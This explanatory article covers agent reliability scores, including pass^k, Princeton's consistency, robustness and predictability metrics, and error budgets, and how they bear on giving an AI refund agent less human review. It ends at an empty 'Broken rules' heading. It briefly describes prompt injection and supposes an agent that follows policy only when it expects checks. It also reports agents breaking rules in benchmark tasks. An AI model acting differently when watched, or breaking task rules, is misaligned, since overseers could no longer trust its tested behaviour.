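# Agent reliability scores and the decision to expand an AI system's use

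## What is an agent reliability score, and what decision is it meant to inform?

An agent reliability score is a single number that summarises how dependably an AI agent behaves when it carries out tasks repeatedly. An agent here is an AI model that completes a task over several steps, using tools to take actions such as searching a database or sending a payment. Researchers and companies compute these scores from repeated tests and track them across versions of an agent. The scores are most directly relevant to deciding whether to expand an agent's use, which can mean giving it more users, more kinds of task, more permissions or less human review.

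An online retailer might use an AI customer-service agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a water bottle arrived broken. The agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, compares the request with the refund policy and proposes a $54 refund. An employee reads and approves the proposal before the company pays. After some months, employees are approving nearly every proposal, and the approvals cost wages and keep customers waiting. The company has to decide whether to let the agent issue refunds of up to $100 without approval.

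### Testing the refund agent

The company would probably start by testing the agent on simulated customers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a test for almost exactly this case, in which the agent has to handle a refund for a frustrated customer. One check is whether the support ticket ends up resolved and the refund processed. Another is whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation. A second language model judges whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. The conversation is limited to ten turns.

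A run is one attempt by the agent at one task. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions in that run, and a grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded or broke a rule. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A test always measures the model and scaffold together, so a retailer that rewrites the agent's instructions has a different agent for testing purposes.

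A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with graders, which lets different people test different agents and compare the results. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes 115 retail customer service tasks, such as returns, exchanges and cancellations. A language model plays the customer. The grader compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state, and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. This is fast and objective, but it leaves most of the trajectory unexamined. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

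### Four kinds of expansion

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence. The evidence stays valid only while those conditions remain materially the same. Expanding the system's use always changes some of them, and the new evidence the company needs depends on which ones change.

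Suppose the retailer opens the agent to customers in a second country. The tasks stay the same, but the new customers phrase requests differently and may write in another language, so the company needs to know whether its test customers resemble them. More requests also mean larger losses. An error rate that produces two wrong refunds in 1,000 requests produces 200 in 100,000, which may cost more than the company can absorb.

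Adding new kinds of task takes the agent further from the existing evidence. If the agent starts to handle warranty claims, its results on refunds come from a different job, so the company needs runs on warranty claims.

Giving an agent more permissions might not change its error rate. But a retailer that raises the refund limit from $100 to $1,000, or lets the agent change a customer's bank details, increases the damage that a single error can do. The company can't tell from the error rate alone whether it can afford the worst case.

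Dropping the approval removes the employees who caught the agent's mistakes, while the customers, tasks and tools stay the same. This makes the retailer's own records easy to misread. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 refunds a week, 2% of them are wrong, and the employees catch 90% of the wrong ones. Only 20 wrong refunds a week get through, an apparent error rate of 0.2%, but without the approval all 200 would. The record of completed refunds reflects the work of both the agent and the employees, whereas the decision depends on how accurate the agent's proposals are before anyone corrects them. A high approval rate doesn't show that accuracy either if the employees have stopped reading the proposals closely.

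In *New Paper*, a blog post on their research into agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar distinction between augmentation, where an agent assists a person, and automation, where it acts unattended. Augmentation tools can be less reliable because someone reviews their output. For unattended workflows and customer-facing bots, they regard reliability as non-negotiable, and they suggest that companies consider requiring reliability thresholds before moving an agent from testing to live use. If the retailer dropped the approval step, its agent would move from augmentation to automation and would need to be more reliable.

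### Why average success is not enough

Most tests of agents report the share of runs that succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this average does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. The average also gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as a deleted file.

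The first of these distinctions affects which refunds the retailer can give to the agent. Two agents could both succeed in 90% of runs. One always mishandles refunds for orders paid for partly with a gift card, which make up a tenth of requests, and gets every other refund right. The retailer can send the gift-card requests to an employee and let the agent handle the rest. The other agent gets one refund in ten wrong with no pattern, so the retailer can't tell in advance which requests to send to an employee.

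Evaluators use two measures to summarize an agent's results over repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where an engineer can test several candidate solutions and keep one that works. A retailer whose agent issues refunds can't choose among attempts this way, because each attempt pays out money. For such agents, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks.

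If an agent succeeds on each run with probability 0.9 and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is above 99.999%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

The two imaginary agents also have different scores on this measure. The agent that fails only on gift-card orders has a pass^8 of 90%, because it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten. The agent that fails at random has a pass^8 of 43%. If runs are independent, that is the lowest pass^8 possible with an average of 90%, and any differences in success rate between tasks raise it. Real agents fall between these extremes. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 that has long since been overtaken, it succeeded in about 61% of retail runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about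 2%. So the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which the 61% average alone does not show.

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs a task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, so the estimate for that task is 20%. Simply raising the observed success rate to the eighth power looks easier but gives inflated results. For a task with a true success rate of 90%, that shortcut applied to ten runs yields about 55% on average, where the correct answer is 43%.

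The assumption that runs are independent is often wrong in live service, because one fault can affect many runs at once. Platform Engineering, a website for engineers who build internal software platforms, describes an agent that resolved support tickets from an internal knowledge base. On its first day, the agent closed 40 tickets with wrong answers because the index it searched was three days out of date. A test that kept the index fresh would not have exposed this failure, however many times the evaluator repeated each task.

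### Where the idea of a tracked number comes from

Software companies used numbers to decide how fast to change a product well before AI agents existed. The closest precedent is the error budget, from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter whose section on error budgets first appeared in an earlier version in 2015, explains the procedure. Product managers set a target for the quarter, such as answering 99.999% of queries successfully. The remaining 0.001% is the budget for failure. A neutral monitoring system measures the actual success rate. If one fault causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail, it uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new versions until the budget runs out, and then engineers work on stability instead.

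The target is deliberately below 100%. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* bases the error budget on the observation that perfect reliability is the wrong goal for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. Past some point, users gain too little from further reliability to justify the work it takes. The retailer could likewise set a tolerable number of wrong small refunds per quarter and bring the approvals back if the agent exceeds it.

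The second precedent, *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), is a Google checklist for judging whether a machine-learning system is ready to launch. It has 28 tests in four sections, which cover data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with excellent monitoring and untested data still scores badly. One test is whether teams examine important subgroups separately, since overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%. Breck and colleagues applied the checklist in interviews with 36 Google teams. They wanted a number because teams struggle to prioritize work whose benefit nobody can quantify.

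Platform Engineering has adapted this checklist into an Agent Reliability Score, also with 28 tests, in areas such as the freshness of the agent's information and limits on its spending. Despite the name, it rates the software platform around an agent and doesn't measure the agent's runs. It also adds up all the points, whereas the original used the lowest section score. A platform with nothing in place in one of the four sections could score 21 out of 28, but would score zero under the 2017 rule.

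### How organisations use such numbers now

Researchers regularly use measures built from repeated runs. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks with many tool calls, reports pass^k on τ-bench and on a successor with more varied simulated customers. Rabanser and colleagues combine measures of consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, and they plan a public index to track it over time.

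The best evidence on how far companies let automated tests decide what an agent may do comes from surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. The surveys cover automated evaluation in general, not just reliability scores. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said they already let some changes go live on automated evaluation alone, with no human review, or were building systems to allow it within a year, down from 75% in July. The August figure includes 32% who already allowed this for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% who were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

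These are small samples. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations that deploy agents. July's had 108, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Renascence. Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. August's group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, but this does not explain the drop, since the share among those people alone fell from 88% to 61%. In the June survey of 157 enterprises, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, the share was two-thirds, though that may include organisations without agents. The share rose and then fell steeply within three months, which looks more like noise and changing respondents than a settled trend. It is safer to conclude that around half or more of the agent-deploying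 organisations in these samples accept, at least for some changes, the step the refund company is considering.

They do so with little confidence in the tests. In June, 5% of respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and in July, according to Renascence, 13% trusted it. Plumb reported that in August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the previous year and then failed in front of customers. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nevertheless rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. Trust in agents themselves was also low in a larger survey from July 2025, in which Harvard Business Review Analytic Services questioned 603 business and technology leaders, with sponsorship from Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato. Only 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes, and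 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, Fortune (2025) reported.

### Why managers and regulators want one number

The people deciding on an expansion often have conflicting interests. At the retailer, the head of customer service pays for the approvals and would like to end them, while the finance department bears the cost of wrong refunds. Google describes the same conflict between developers, whom the company judges on speed, and reliability engineers, whom it judges on stability. Without an agreed measure, the outcome may depend on who negotiates better. A threshold that both sides accept in advance makes the decision repeatable and is harder to dismiss as a launch date approaches. Google adds that this only works if someone has the authority to stop a launch when the score misses the threshold.

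A single number also helps a manager who oversees dozens of agents and cannot read thousands of trajectories. It can show that last week's update made an agent worse, and it gives engineers a measure to improve.

A published threshold also lets regulators hold competing companies to the same standard and gives outside inspectors something to check. Regulators already rely on such figures elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an international standard for safety systems whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Each of those figures applies to a defined kind of failure, but an agent reliability score usually combines several measures, so good results on one can offset bad results on another.

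## How is a reliability score calculated?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have published the most fully specified reliability score so far. They surveyed how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control judge whether a system is dependable, and found that engineers in these fields ask much the same questions: whether the system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it copes when conditions change (robustness), whether anyone can tell when it is likely to fail (predictability) and how much harm its failures do (safety). The team turned these questions into twelve metrics for AI agents, each running from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The overall reliability score, R, averages the results for consistency, robustness and predictability, while safety gets a separate score.

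### The tests

The team used two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, is a set of questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The team used 165 of these questions. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, where agents change and cancel bookings for simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

Every agent attempts each task five times under identical conditions, or 825 runs for GAIA alone. It then repeats the tasks with reworded instructions, failing tools and altered data formats. After a task, the team asks the agent how confident it is in its result, and a language model reads the agent's trajectory to check for broken rules.

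Where possible, the team also set a parameter called temperature to zero, which switches off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choices. Some variation remains, partly because server load can affect how calculations are rounded. Some agents may need a higher temperature to perform best, and the team warns that its figures might overestimate how reliable those agents can be.

### Consistency

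Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's result is the average over all tasks. To see where the formula comes from, imagine picking one of the runs at random, putting it back and picking again. The chance that both picks have the same outcome is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 if all the runs agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. Stretching that range so that it goes from 0 to 1 gives (2p − 1)². The team's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains that this formula replaced one that wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes.

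Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each:

| Successes in five runs | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The agent's outcome consistency is 2.40 / 4 = 0.60. One failure in five runs lowers a task's score by almost two-thirds, yet the task the agent never solves scores as high as the one it always solves. If the agent began solving the unsolved task in three of five runs, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, but its outcome consistency would fall to 0.36. Its pass^5 would stay at 25%, because it would still solve only one of the four tasks in all five runs.

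Five runs give a coarse estimate of consistency. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task, its true consistency on that task is 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and the estimate averages 0.2.

Two further metrics compare the actions an agent takes. For example, the refund agent might pay the correct amount in each of three runs. In run A, it verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and issues the refund. In run B, it reads the policy before looking up the order. In run C, it skips the identity check.

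Trajectory distribution consistency compares how often each type of action occurs, whatever the order. The calculation turns each run into a list of proportions. In run A, each of the four actions makes up a quarter of the total, and in run C each of the three remaining actions makes up a third. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then measures how far apart two such lists, P and Q, are by comparing each with their average, M:

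JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P‖M) is the sum, over all action types, of P × log₂(P / M). It is zero when P and M are identical and grows as they become more different. Comparing each run with the average avoids dividing by zero when an action appears in only one run. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence between two runs ranges from 0, when their actions occur in identical proportions, to 1, when they have no actions in common. It is 0 between runs A and B, which contain the same actions, and about 0.14 between A and C.

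Trajectory sequence consistency also accounts for order. It is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Turning the four-step run A into run B takes two edits, so their sequence consistency is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Turning A into C takes one deletion, which gives 0.75.

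The paper subtracts the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from 1, but the dashboard's technical page, Princeton University's *Methodology*, takes the square root of the divergence first and compares only successful runs. Averaging the two trajectory metrics gives runs A and B a score of 0.75 under both versions. Runs A and C score 0.81 with the plain divergence and 0.69 with the square root. So under the paper's formula, skipping the identity check counts as more consistent than a harmless change of order. Both metrics treat all actions as equally important, so an auditor would still have to read the trajectories to find the missing check.

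Resource consistency measures how much an agent's costs, running time and number of tool calls vary between runs. For each resource, the calculation divides the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV). Then

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

If four refunds cost 10 cents each to process and a fifth costs 60 cents, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents. The coefficient of variation (CV) is 1, and the score for that resource alone would be exp(−1), or 0.37. A retailer might not care about a 50-cent difference, but the score would be the same if every cost were a thousand times larger.

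### Robustness

Each of the three robustness metrics divides an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones:

robustness = min(altered accuracy / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent scores 0.90 if its accuracy falls from 80% to 72% or from 10% to 9%. If the alteration raises accuracy, the score stays at 1.

Prompt robustness concerns the wording of the request. GPT-4o rewords each task in five ways that keep its meaning. By default, these versions imitate how people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A customer might write "bottle came smashed, refund pls". In the airline tasks, the simulated customer keeps up the same style for the rest of the conversation.

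To measure environment robustness, the team changes the format of the data and tools but not their content. For example, a flight database might return a departure time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or label a field "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number". Companies make such changes when they update their software.

To test fault robustness, the software gives every tool call a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error. In the published code outline, however, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, and passes an error to the agent only if all three retries fail. That happens in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls per run would receive no errors in roughly four runs out of five, so a high fault robustness score is weaker evidence than the 20% figure suggests.

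### Predictability

The predictability metrics use the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the agent states after finishing a task. Other methods could estimate the chance of success from a model's internal calculations or train a separate system to predict failures. The team chose self-assessment because companies that use commercial models generally can't see those calculations, and because the alternatives add cost or need labelled data.

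Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. The calculation sorts tasks into ten bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. This average is the expected calibration error:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total.

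Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. It is usually called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it solved than about a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The third metric uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence (c) and outcome (y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure). The team subtracts it from 1 so that higher is better:

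Brier metric = 1 − average of (c − y)²

The best strategy for an agent under this metric is to state its true chance of success. Three imaginary agents that each solve seven tasks in ten show how the metrics differ:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | AUROC | Brier metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% on every task | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 90% on successes, 40% on failures | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.945 |

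The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer couldn't use that number to decide which refunds to check. The last agent is less well calibrated but much more useful, because the retailer could send every refund it rates below 50% to an employee. The Brier metric ranks the last agent highest, but it still gives a high score to the agent that always states 70%. Any agent that states its own average success rate, p, on every task scores 1 − p(1 − p), which is never below 0.75.

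These results apply only partly to the refund agent, because agents in the tests report their confidence after finishing a task, when the refund agent would already have paid. To send doubtful refunds to an employee, the retailer would need the agent's confidence before payment, and would have to test whether that earlier estimate is as accurate.

### Operational safety

In this framework, safety means only how often an agent breaks set rules while doing its job and how serious the consequences are. A language model, again GPT-4o, checks each trajectory against a list of constraints. The airline agent must charge and refund correct amounts, verify customers' identities, protect other customers' data and cancel only what the customer requested or confirmed.

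Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For the remaining tasks, the judge rates severity from 0 to 10, and the team converts the rating into a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). If a task involves several violations, only the worst counts. The judge's instructions place exposure of personal data between 6 and 8, which converts to a weight of 0.5, while destroying data usually gets the full weight of 1. The harm severity metric is 1 minus the average weight among tasks with violations, so a high value means mild violations. The two metrics combine as

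safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Risk is defined in a standard way, as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The score is 1 minus this risk, so an agent that caused the most serious kind of harm in one task in a hundred, and broke no rules otherwise, would score 0.99.

### Combining the metrics

The rest of the calculation consists of simple averages:

consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resource) / 3

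robustness = (fault + environment + prompt) / 3

predictability = Brier metric

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

"Trajectory" here is the mean of the two trajectory metrics. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from R so that good results in other areas cannot hide severe violations.

The dashboard page Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* gives every metric for that OpenAI model on the airline tasks, which makes it possible to follow the whole calculation:

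| Metric | Result | Weight in R |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 1/9 |
| Trajectory distribution consistency | 0.857 | 1/18 |
| Trajectory sequence consistency | 0.754 | 1/18 |
| Resource consistency | 0.811 | 1/9 |
| Fault robustness | 1.000 | 1/9 |
| Environment robustness | 0.894 | 1/9 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1/9 |
| Brier metric | 0.695 | 1/3 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | none |
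| AUROC | 0.567 | none |
| Compliance | 0.949 | none |
| Harm severity | 0.375 | none |

The agent scores 0.804 for consistency, 0.922 for robustness and 0.695 for predictability, and the average of the three, R, is 0.81. It broke a rule in 5.1% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625, so its safety score is 1 − 0.051 × 0.625, or 0.968.

Eight of the twelve metrics count toward R. The Brier metric makes up a third of R, three times the share of outcome consistency. Calibration and AUROC are not counted separately because the Brier metric already reflects both.

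The dashboard's main leaderboard then averages R across the two benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, has an R of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model, so its overall score is 0.84.

### Why an agent that usually fails can score 1.0

None of these formulas directly gives an agent a higher score for solving more tasks. An agent that always solves the same one task in ten and always fails the other nine can have a perfect R of 1.0. Its outcome consistency is 1 because it gets the same result on each task in every run. The other consistency metrics are also 1 if it takes the same steps at the same cost every time. Its robustness is 1 because its accuracy is 10% under both normal and altered conditions. Its Brier metric is 1 if it states 100% confidence on the task it solves and 0% on the rest.

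Real agents are far from this extreme, but some combine low accuracy with fairly high scores. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, a dashboard table of 12 agents, one agent with 20.0% accuracy has an R of 0.76, while another with 74.7% accuracy has 0.80. In a larger table of 15 agents, on the dashboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent solves 25.7% of the questions and another solves 76.2%, but both score 0.82. GPT-5.5 solves 62.8% and scores lower than both, at 0.79.

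Accuracy and R are still correlated in practice, at about 0.76 across the 15 agents. Predictability probably explains part of this, since weaker agents have often been overconfident, and an agent that assigns a high probability to success and then fails gets a poor Brier metric.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. Accuracy measures whether an agent succeeds, while R is meant to describe how it succeeds and fails, so that people can compare agents of different ability. The team argues that a separate score is useful because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that the score would be redundant for an agent that never fails, since it would be consistent and could truthfully state full confidence every time.

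This differs from the classical engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a set period under set conditions. By that definition, an agent that fails nine tasks in ten is very unreliable, even if its failures are predictable. The team acknowledges the difference but argues that the classical definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, agents receive an open-ended range of requests, and their operating conditions keep changing. The team therefore describes its metrics as a working method that researchers can use while they develop more formal ones.

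The argument is persuasive for general-purpose agents, but weaker for a company that wants an agent to do one well-defined job. The online retailer knows roughly which refund requests it receives and can define a wrong refund. It could sample real requests and estimate directly how often the agent would handle them correctly. That estimate is close to the classical measure and more relevant to the retailer's decision than R.

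Separating reliability from accuracy can still help when deciding whether to expand an agent's use. An agent that fails on most requests can be useful if its failures are as predictable as those of the agent that failed only on gift-card orders, but a minimum accuracy requirement across all requests would rule it out. R alone can't identify such an agent, because a score of 0.76 could come from an agent that is competent in a small area or from one that tolerates altered data formats well but is otherwise erratic.

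The results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, show how misleading R can be on its own. On the airline tasks it had an R of 0.70, according to Princeton University's dashboard page *Claude 3 Haiku*. It succeeded in 20.5% of runs and broke at least one rule in about 64% of tasks. Its robustness was still 0.98, because an agent that solves so few tasks has little accuracy to lose. A company that required an R of 0.70 before expanding an agent's use would have accepted this one. The retailer would need separate minimums for accuracy and safety on the tasks it plans to hand over, with R as additional evidence about how the agent fails.

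### What the authors leave out

The robustness tests cover natural variation and incidental faults, such as a customer's typos or a server that times out, but not deliberate attacks. For example, they don't include prompt injection, a common attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will follow them. The safety check does look for cases where the airline agent gives in to emotional appeals or false claims of authority, but only in ordinary benchmark conversations, not ones designed to find that agent's weak points.

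The score also excludes value alignment, which concerns whether an agent's goals match what people want from it. The metrics measure what an agent does during tests but provide no evidence about why. An agent that followed the refund policy only because it expected someone to check could get the same score as one that would follow it anyway.

The score also excludes cost, speed and the ability to explain decisions, although resource consistency measures how much cost and speed vary. It leaves out uptime and ease of repair because these depend mainly on the servers and software that run the agent. The team leaves groups of interacting agents to future research, along with long sessions, in which small errors can build up over hours or days. It recommends using the metrics alongside human oversight, testing in isolated environments and monitoring after release.

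## What have reliability measurements of current agents found?

The Princeton team applied its metrics to agents built from 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steeply over that period, while the overall reliability score rose more slowly and some of its components hardly changed.

### The models and tasks

Each GAIA question has one short correct answer, and a program checks for an exact match. A typical question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the latest census. Questions at the easiest of the three levels take one or two steps, while the hardest take six or more and may combine web searches, spreadsheets and code. People typically get over 90% of the questions right.

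The airline tasks in τ-bench are closer to the refund agent's job because the agent has to follow company policy and change records. A simulated customer might want a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no insurance. There are only 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were released in April and May 2026. All the models took the same tests and, within each benchmark, used the same scaffold (the software around the model). This makes them easier to compare but doesn't show how each would perform with a better scaffold.

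That difference can be large. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% on it with the general-purpose scaffold that the team also uses for GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 78% with Anthropic's scaffold, according to Princeton University's *Claude Code*. These figures measure accuracy, but a scaffold that changes accuracy so much could easily change reliability too. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test more scaffolds.

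### Overall gains

This selection of results comes from several dashboard pages, including Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Model and release date | Tasks | Accuracy | R | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | Airline | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
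| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | Airline | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Airline | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Airline | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Airline | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
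| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Across all 15 agents on GAIA, accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, but R ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85. The team also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

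Whether the gains count as small depends partly on how they are measured. Claude 3 Haiku already had an R of 0.70 on the airline tasks, which left little room for later models to improve. GPT-5.5 closed 63% of the gap between Haiku's R and a perfect score, and 74% of the gap in accuracy. By this measure, reliability lagged accuracy only slightly on the airline tasks. The lag is clearer on GAIA, where the newer of the two Flash models closed 61% of the gap in accuracy but 38% in R.

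The same model can also score very differently on the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5's overall consistency is 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency remains low for many agents. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on GAIA, which means that on between 42% and 63% of the questions, it succeeded in some of its five runs and failed in others. The exact share depends on how the runs split. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 0.84, the share is between 17% and 25%.

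Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in their blog post on an earlier version of the study. They used the old formula, so these figures are actually the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Among Google's models from early 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an outcome consistency of 0.73 on the airline tasks, compared with 0.66 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some weak agents look consistent because they keep failing. The least accurate agent on GAIA, which solved 12.9% of the questions, had the same outcome consistency as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 79.2%.

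Agents also tend to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their sequence. Rabanser and colleagues see this as a sign of unstable planning. The evidence is weak, though, because the two metrics use different scales and a harmless swap of two steps lowers only the sequence score.

Costs varied more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5's resource consistency was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks, which corresponds to a standard deviation in cost of about half the mean and about 17% of the mean, respectively. For most models, costs were less predictable on GAIA's harder questions, where Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions.

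### Robustness

Most agents handled technical faults and altered data formats well, but rewording the request often lowered their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, though it is less surprising given that agents encountered an error in only about 2% of calls. The researchers also acknowledge that their tests cover a small part of what can change in live use, and leave out database migrations and new tool versions.

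Rewording the prompts cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA from 46.7% to about 32%, a prompt robustness of 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell less, from 79.2% to about 70%. GPT-5.5 lost 9% of its accuracy on GAIA and none on the airline tasks.

The team suggests that the tasks explain the difference between the benchmarks. An airline request allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, a similar misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. If that explanation is right, a retailer's agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds should be less sensitive to wording than one that searches the web for answers.

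### Predictability

Newer models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones. On the airline tasks, calibration rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained models to be less overconfident, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private.

Rising accuracy could produce much of the same effect. An agent that states 90% confidence on every task has a calibration of 0.60 if it solves half of them and 0.90 if it solves 80%. Its calibration improves even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail.

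Discrimination measures that ability directly, and it has improved much less. On GAIA, AUROC fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although calibration rose. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 reached 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. If a retailer used Gemini 3.5 Flash and had employees check the half of refunds the model was least confident about, they might catch little more than half of the errors, about as many as random selection would catch.

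### Broken rules

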